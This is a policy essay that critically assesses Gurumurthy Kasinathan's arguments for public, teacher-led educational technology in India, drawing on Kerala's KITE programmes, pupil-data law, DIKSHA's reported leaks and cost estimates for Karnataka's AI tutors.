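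The collapse of BYJU'S counts against Kasinathan's fear of monopoly, at least for companies that sell lessons. BYJU'S had more money than any rival, aggressive salespeople, a partnership with Google and a state government as a customer, but it still failed to lock in enough customers to stay solvent. Families could stop paying, and they had little reason to keep using a library of videos just because other families did.

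His warning about dependence looks stronger. He wrote that apps can disappear because their vendors close, and that schools can do nothing about it. Lessons already stored on a tablet may keep working for a while, but they need revising when the syllabus changes, and a school cannot revise them without the right to edit them. How much harm this did in Andhra Pradesh depends on how much its teachers had come to rely on the videos. If they had kept their textbooks and their own lesson plans, the state lost a supplement and some money, a much smaller loss than the hollowed-out school system he predicted.

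### Who owns a pupil's answers

A representative of Educational Initiatives, interviewed by Kasinathan for his 2019 paper, argued that the company owned the data on pupils' answers because its Mindspark platform had captured it. Kasinathan thinks Google and Facebook treat their users' data in much the same way. He objects more strongly when the users are children, who cannot give informed consent and are easier to manipulate. A company that starts collecting data in Class 1 may also know a great deal about a person by the time she is an adult.

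NITI Aayog had suggested a data market as one answer. In its example, a diagnostic centre would pay patients for permission to sell their scans. Kasinathan doubts this could work fairly for schools. Millions of families would face a handful of buyers, each able to set take-it-or-leave-it terms, as happens now when people install an app. It is also unclear whether the school or the parent would be the seller.

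Parents can sometimes stop a data-sharing deal. Kasinathan reports that Karnataka's education department asked a private company to digitise student data, but cancelled the agreement after parents objected to sharing the data and the public protested. Parents could object because they had heard about the agreement, but they have no such chance when an app sends data in the background.

Kasinathan proposes that the school, teachers and parents own the data together, with the school as its custodian. Nobody outside the school could see the data until it had been combined and the names removed. Schools would control their own data and algorithms, and join with others at district level where they needed a larger pool. He also suggests that the public education system set up data cooperatives to manage shared data in the public interest.

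Kasinathan asks who may sell the data, but joint ownership also raises the question of who may share it. If the teachers want an adaptive program and a third of the parents refuse, joint ownership does not settle who decides. Removing names gives limited protection in a small school, where there may be only one girl of a certain age from a certain village. Many schools also could not practically keep the records themselves. The Christian Science Monitor reported that fewer than half of India's schools had a computer in 2022. For schools without one, the district would have to hold the records, or a company would hold them on its behalf.

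### DIKSHA and the law

The strongest evidence for his concern about privacy comes from Human Rights Watch. In 2022 it published tests of more than 160 educational products that governments had recommended during the school closures. Nearly nine in ten put children's privacy or other rights at risk, or violated them. Kasinathan cites this report, but he also writes that nobody can prevent data collection in proprietary software because outsiders cannot inspect its source code. The investigation is a partial answer to that, because its researchers did not need the companies' help to see where the apps sent data, although they could not see what the companies did with it afterwards.

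One of the products was DIKSHA, the Indian government's own platform of lessons and teacher training. The Christian Science Monitor cites reports, including some by Human Rights Watch, that DIKSHA leaked data on millions of students and teachers and could track their locations. The government did not comment on the reports. DIKSHA meets two of Kasinathan's main conditions because it has no shareholders and runs on openly licensed software. It still exposed children's data, which is the most serious objection to treating public ownership as a safeguard.

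Kasinathan's 2024 article offers an answer to the leak, though he does not discuss it. He separates control from ownership and warns that any centralised system, public or private, is open to unlimited data collection. He would keep as much control as possible in schools and districts, with a few common rules from the centre. This would limit the damage from any single leak, since a thief who broke into one district's system would get only that district's records. But it would require hundreds of districts to run secure systems, and some would do it badly. A state with few skilled staff may protect children better with one well-guarded system that collects very little and, for example, never records where a child is.

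Indian law so far offers limited protection for pupils' data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires a parent's verifiable consent before an organisation uses a child's data, and it bans tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising aimed at children. The government's rules, published in November 2025, exempt schools from the consent requirement and the tracking ban when they monitor pupils for educational activities or safety. An adaptive program that a school uses in lessons might well fall under this exemption. The rules also postponed the main duties for 18 months, so the protections for children are not due to take effect until May 2027.

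Prateek Waghre, then director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Christian Science Monitor that the law would not really apply to AI offered as part of public digital infrastructure. The Act lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order, but it does not exempt public platforms as a class. Kasinathan objects to take-it-or-leave-it terms because parental consent means little if a child needs the app to do her homework.

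### Regulating the companies

Kasinathan wants governments to regulate educational AI before it causes harm. Borrowing from the American media critic Neil Postman, he argues that people see a technology's benefits at once but often learn of its harms much later, when schools may already depend on it. He wants governments to require outside scrutiny of algorithms, and would use AI mainly to help teachers, for instance by showing them patterns in pupils' mistakes. But waiting also has a downside. If Rajasthan had held back Mindspark until nobody had any doubts about it, thousands of children would have learned less mathematics.

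Two claims he uses to support this case are wrong. He writes that Microsoft took direct control of ChatGPT once its potential for profit was clear. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and gained a great deal of influence but not control. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without Microsoft's agreement, though he returned within days with Microsoft's backing. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would hold a stake of about 27 per cent and that a non-profit foundation would remain in control. His broader point, that a project begun as a non-profit became a commercial business, is correct.

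He also writes that China has banned for-profit EdTech and required companies to make their algorithms open. His source is a July 2021 article about online tutoring, and the policy it describes is narrower than he suggests. The Chinese government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects, up to about the age of 15, to become non-profits, and barred them from raising money on the stock market. It did not ban companies from selling educational software or devices. Separate rules, in force since March 2022, require companies to explain the basic principles of their recommendation algorithms to users and to register some algorithms with the regulator, but not to publish the code. Copying China's tutoring rules would therefore stop something like the BYJU'S sales pitch to parents, but do little about a platform that schools had chosen to buy.

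## The public, teacher-run alternative and the Kerala example

As an alternative to software bought from companies, Kasinathan wants software that governments pay for, teachers help design, and anyone may copy. In the 2019 paper, he cited Leslie Loble, an Australian education official who wanted pupils to have a say too. Kasinathan asked developers to publish their algorithms as open source so that reviewers could check a program's assumptions about the curriculum and teachers could find out how it works. He also wanted research and pilots before wide use.

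The AI he favours is mainly a tool for teachers. If a teacher set fifty pupils a page of subtraction, software could show her that eighteen of them always take the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 38 becomes 26, and suggest a few ways of teaching borrowing. She might choose one, or pair those pupils with classmates who got the sums right. An adaptive program could find the same pattern and send each of the eighteen a separate exercise without her knowing. IT for Change reports that Kasinathan set two conditions at the 2021 webinar: algorithms in education must be open source, and schools should use AI only when it empowers teachers. Mindspark would probably fail both, because a company owns it and it teaches pupils directly.

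### "Free" and "free of cost"

Kasinathan calls his alternative public EdTech. In the 2024 article, he sorts technology into four types by who pays for it and who owns it. Three are software released openly by a government or a non-profit that funds it, or by a company that earns its money from services such as support. He counts all three as public EdTech. The fourth is proprietary technology, whose owner forbids others to change or copy it.

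The licence therefore matters more than who wrote the software. Moodle, a program for running online courses, belongs in the third type because an Australian company develops it but anyone may copy and alter it. A closed program belongs in the fourth type even if a government department owns it.

He also distinguishes "free" software from "gratis" software. Gmail is gratis because users pay nothing, but they cannot study the program, change it or share copies, and Google can change the terms at any time. Free and open-source software lets users do all three. A teacher whose gratis quiz app has no Kannada menus must wait for the company to add them, whereas anyone with the skill can translate a free program, as IT for Change has done in Kannada and Hindi. Kasinathan admits that free software can be as useless or harmful in a classroom as any other kind.

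His economic argument is that copying software costs almost nothing. If a state spends 50 million rupees writing a program, giving it to 14,000 schools costs little more than giving it to 1,000. A company that owned the program could charge every school.

NITI Aayog took the opposite view in 2018, arguing that innovators need strong intellectual property rights to be confident of profiting. Kasinathan replied that such rights give others only permission to use AI, on the owner's terms. But someone has to pay to develop a program and improve it for years. Educational Initiatives had been collecting pupils' answers for about 18 years by 2019, and Kasinathan names no openly licensed program with trial results to match Mindspark's.

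### Kerala's teachers

Kasinathan cites Kerala in response to doubts about whether governments can produce good software. While other states outsourced their computer rooms under the Build, Own, Operate and Transfer model, in 2002 Kerala began a programme called IT@School, which used free software and put teachers in charge of bringing computers into lessons.

Its successor, Kerala Infrastructure and Technology for Education (KITE), is a state body with teachers on its staff at state, district and sub-district levels. These teachers maintain computers, train colleagues and run a library of openly licensed lessons. According to Kasinathan, private vendors supply none of the educational software or content.

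KITE's E-Language Lab teaches English to Classes 1 to 8. Teachers chose stories from StoryWeaver, an open online library for children, then recorded readings, acted out scenes and added exercises in KITE's studio. KITE put the results on Moodle. Another state could copy the whole lab and translate it without asking permission or paying a fee.

However, Kerala was already unusual, with a literacy rate of about 94 per cent and schools that did well in achievement surveys. A state with capable officials and well-educated teachers might have succeeded with vendors too, or at least written better contracts. Kasinathan wrote in 2019 that other states were gradually adopting the teacher-led approach, but he did not give their results, which would be a better test of it.

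### The language lab in use

Kasinathan wrote in 2024 that Kerala had smoothly introduced the lab in 14,000 schools within one school year, and took this as proof that the public model was mature. *KITE E-Language Lab End-line Study Report* (Padma Shree, Kasinathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a less smooth introduction. The researchers visited 15 schools that had the lab and three that did not. Nine of the 15 said they held a session at least once a week, but only four had finished more than five stories with any class, and six had finished one or two. Pupils worked one to one with the lab in three schools. In the others, teachers often played the story to the whole class. Four schools had the lab installed on five or fewer computers. The figure of 14,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many schools used the lab regularly.

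The researchers tested pupils in Classes 3, 5 and 7 and found improvement on almost every measure since the previous August. In one Class 3 group, the share who could remember most or all of a recording rose from 17 to 75 per cent. But the study tested only eight pupils from each class, so 75 per cent is six children. KITE's district offices chose the schools, and each district had only one comparison school. In one district, the Class 3 pupils without the lab were better at describing a picture than those with it.

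The testers also changed. In the first round, some schools had their own teachers do the testing, while the research team did all of it in the last. Pupils improved more where the lab ran every week, which is encouraging, although those schools may also have had keener teachers or more computers.

IT for Change's *Impact Study of KITE E-Cube English Language Lab* calls this a third-party assessment, which overstates the assessment's independence. The *KITE E-Language Lab Midline Study Report* (2023), by IT for Change and RIESI, a Bengaluru institute specialising in English teaching, has "Prepared for: KITE" on its title page. The final report lists KITE as a research partner and Kasinathan as a co-ordinator. To their credit, Padma Shree and colleagues published the awkward findings about how little some schools used the lab.

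### Lessons by television

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, KITE broadcast lessons called First Bell on its own television channel. It identified families without digital devices and found donors to provide the devices, while teachers held classes online. Kasinathan concedes that online lessons did not reach pupils in remote hill areas and tribal settlements, and could not replace school.

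He cites parents' views as evidence that the effort worked. In a UNICEF survey of six Indian states, more than two-thirds of parents said their children had fallen behind. In Kerala, about 70 per cent thought their children had learned at least as much as they would have in school, and over 90 per cent said pupils were talking to their teachers.

Parents can see whether a teacher phones, but they are less able to judge how well a child reads. The Annual Status of Education Report, which tests children, found that 52.1 per cent of Class 3 pupils in rural Kerala could read a Class 2 text in 2018 and 38.7 per cent in 2022. Across rural India the figure fell from 27.3 to 20.5 per cent. Kerala stayed well ahead, but its share of readers fell by about a quarter, as did the country's. The results include private schools, and young children are probably the hardest to teach by television. The results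 are therefore not conclusive evidence of how well First Bell worked for older pupils, but they suggest that many parents were too optimistic.

### KITE and AI since 2024

KITE's best-known AI work since 2024 has been teaching people about the technology. That year it began training about 80,000 secondary teachers to use AI tools, and a new Class 7 textbook had pupils build a program that recognises facial expressions. Little KITEs, a programme it started in 2018, gives pupils in 2,173 high schools practice in robotics and AI. *Empowering Adolescents with Future-Ready Skills study on the Little KITEs programme*, by Radhakrishnan, George and Kasinathan, found that pupils had moved from using technology to designing it. The study was a joint project of UNICEF and KITE, and is the second favourable evaluation of KITE's work that Kasinathan helped to write.

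The Pioneer's *Kerala's Digital Square, AI-robotics training to reach 6,000 schools* (2026) reported that the state's new government plans to train high school students in AI and robotics and to improve digital facilities in about 6,000 primary schools. The public programme has survived each change of power between rival coalitions since 2002. This suggests that it is durable, but it is little evidence of whether a state could run an AI tutor for millions of pupils.

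### IT for Change's own AI software

IT for Change has built a small AI system on Kasinathan's principles. Its paper *Open Decentralized AI-based Assessments for English language teachers in government schools* describes the system, which assesses spoken English, a task that teachers with large classes rarely have time for. Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech-recognition model, turns a pupil's speech into text. Other programs then measure vocabulary and look for grammatical errors. Rules written by IT for Change's programmers and language specialists turn the results into advice for the teacher, who can adjust the rules to suit her class. The software works offline on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, so a school can keep the recordings on its own premises.

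The organisation tried it in a small number of government schools with help from Kerala's education department. It calls the results encouraging but gives no figures. A teacher would first want to know how often the program's assessment agrees with her own. A speech model trained mostly on fluent speakers may transcribe a child's "he go" as "he goes", and the grammar check would then miss the error.

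The software is also less open than Kasinathan's principles require. IT for Change says it will "eventually" release the program as free software. The grammar corrector's licence forbids commercial use, so a firm could not sell a service built on it, although Kasinathan's third type of ownership depends on such services.

Other organisations are making similar tools. Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, has software that listens to pupils reading aloud and reports missed words and reading speed to the teacher. Government schools in Gujarat and Rajasthan have used it. IndiaAI, the central government's AI programme, lists BharatGen Yojaka, a tool that assesses spoken language in public schools. EdTech Hub reports that a team working with Pakistan's education ministry has trained open-source models to assess children reading in English and Urdu, though this too is still a proof of concept. So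 Kasinathan's preference for AI that informs the teacher is practical, at least for narrow jobs that small models can do.

### Paying for every answer

Large language models are harder to fit into his economic argument. Kasinathan treats hardware as "a relatively passive component" that a state buys for its schools, while software costs almost nothing to copy. A chatbot needs computing power for every reply, so a state that copies one also takes on running costs that rise with use. His example of a successful public platform, India's Unified Payments Interface, has similar costs. People pay nothing to transfer money, but each transfer costs something to process, and the government has subsidised banks for handling small payments.

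A state can use an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have released the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for some of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models. A model meets Kasinathan's definition of commercial open technology if its licence also allows changes and sharing. The companies cannot take back the copies a state already has, even if they stop releasing new models.

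Karnataka's plan for an AI tutor offers a way to estimate the running cost. In its budget of 6 March 2026 (PRS Legislative Research, *Karnataka budget analysis 2026 27*), the state announced the tutor for 1.228 million pupils in Classes 8 to 12. Careers360 reported an estimated cost of about 50 million rupees, or roughly 41 rupees a pupil.

Suppose that 60,000 of these pupils are using the tutor at any moment in a six-hour school day, which would give each pupil about 18 minutes a day. If each user receives 200 words a minute, the system must produce 200,000 words a second. If one processor running a small model can produce 1,000 words a second in total, the state would need 200 processors. IndiaAI has offered processors at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, so 200 school days would cost 15.6 million rupees, less than a third of the budget. A model that needed ten times as much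 computing would cost 156 million rupees, about three times the budget.

On these assumptions, a state could afford to run a small model for everyone, but not a much larger one. The estimate understates the full cost because of the subsidy, and it leaves out devices, internet connections and staff. Even so, the expense does not rule out a public AI tutor, but it means a poor state cannot simply take a copy from Kerala, as it could with the language lab.

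Running models in schools would reduce the cost of central computing and suit Kasinathan's wish for local control. In August 2026 Karnataka launched KEO, an AI-enabled computer developed through the state's electronics corporation. webindia123's *KEO launch to take AI computing to every government school in Karnataka* (2026) reported that the chief minister wanted every government school pupil to have the chance to learn and build with such technology. But a model that fits on a cheap computer will usually explain things worse than one in a data centre, and each school would need someone to maintain the machines. Kerala has KITE's teachers to do this, but most states have no comparable staff.

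### What open code can show

Publishing the code is also a weaker safeguard for a language model than for the adaptive software Kasinathan first wrote about. In adaptive software, a reviewer can read a rule that sends a pupil who answers 312 to an exercise on place value, and can object to it. Nobody can tell by reading a language model's billions of weights whether it will give a struggling child the answer or ask her to try again. Companies that release weights rarely release all the training data, so reviewers cannot search it for the urban, upper-caste and male bias that Kasinathan finds in Indian syllabuses.

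Teachers can still test how the model behaves. They could write several hundred wrong answers in Kannada, attach names that suggest different castes or religions, and compare the replies. They could do the same with a closed chatbot, but its owner might replace the model a week later. A state with its own copy can keep the version it tested. The state can also publish the model's standing instructions, such as not giving an answer until the pupil has tried twice, and let teachers rewrite them. Open weights would therefore give schools much of the control Kasinathan wants, but he would have to ask for published tests as well as published code.

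### Three programmes in Karnataka

Karnataka now has three AI programmes for government schools, and they differ on Kasinathan's criteria. He does not appear to have commented on any of them, so this comparison applies his criteria but does not report his views. Deccan Herald reported on Shiksha Copilot, which writes lesson plans and classroom activities at teachers' request, and separately on Kalika Deepa, which teaches mathematics, English and Kannada. The Wire reported that the AI tutor in the 2026 budget is for self-learning and that the state will work with IIT Dharwad, a public engineering institute, to provide it.

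| Programme | Who provides it | Who uses it | Planned reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiksha Copilot | Microsoft Research India and the non-profit Shikshana Foundation | Teachers | 1,000 teachers in 750 schools at first |
| Kalika Deepa | EkStep Foundation, a non-profit | Pupils | 144,062 pupils in 1,145 schools |
| AI tutor in the 2026 budget | Karnataka government and IIT Dharwad | Pupils | 1.228 million pupils |

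Shiksha Copilot comes closest to Kasinathan's idea of what AI should do, because the teacher asks for material and decides whether to use it. Its weakness is Microsoft's role, because if the software is proprietary, teachers may come to depend on a planning tool that the company can change or withdraw. Teachers could also lose the habit of planning for themselves, even if the code were open.

Kalika Deepa illustrates his distinction between free and gratis. The education department emphasised that EkStep was running it "free of cost", yet set aside 13.8 million rupees for internet services, headphones and training, or about 96 rupees a pupil. That is more than twice the estimated cost per pupil of the state's own AI tutor. EkStep created the openly licensed software behind DIKSHA, but Deccan Herald does not mention a licence for Kalika Deepa. The department expanded the programme from three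 schools to 1,145 after noticing better reading and mathematics in the pilot. Kasinathan asked for pilots, but three schools are too few to justify such a large expansion.

The AI tutor does best on ownership because public bodies are behind it, though it would count as public EdTech only if they released it openly. It does worst on intended use, because its announced use is teaching pupils directly, which Kasinathan distrusts most. His criteria do not settle whether a company's tool for teachers is better or worse than a government's tool for pupils. The state could improve all three programmes by requiring in its agreements open licences and reports that show teachers where their pupils go wrong.

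Karnataka is still looking to companies for help. In October 2026 the chief minister told officials to explore working with private partners on AI training in government schools from Class 6, and Google expressed interest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Plans to Introduce AI Training in Govt Schools From Class 6* (2026). Kasinathan has long wanted secondary pupils to learn about AI, but given his criticism of the old computer-room contracts, he would want to know whether Karnataka's own teachers will write and teach this course.
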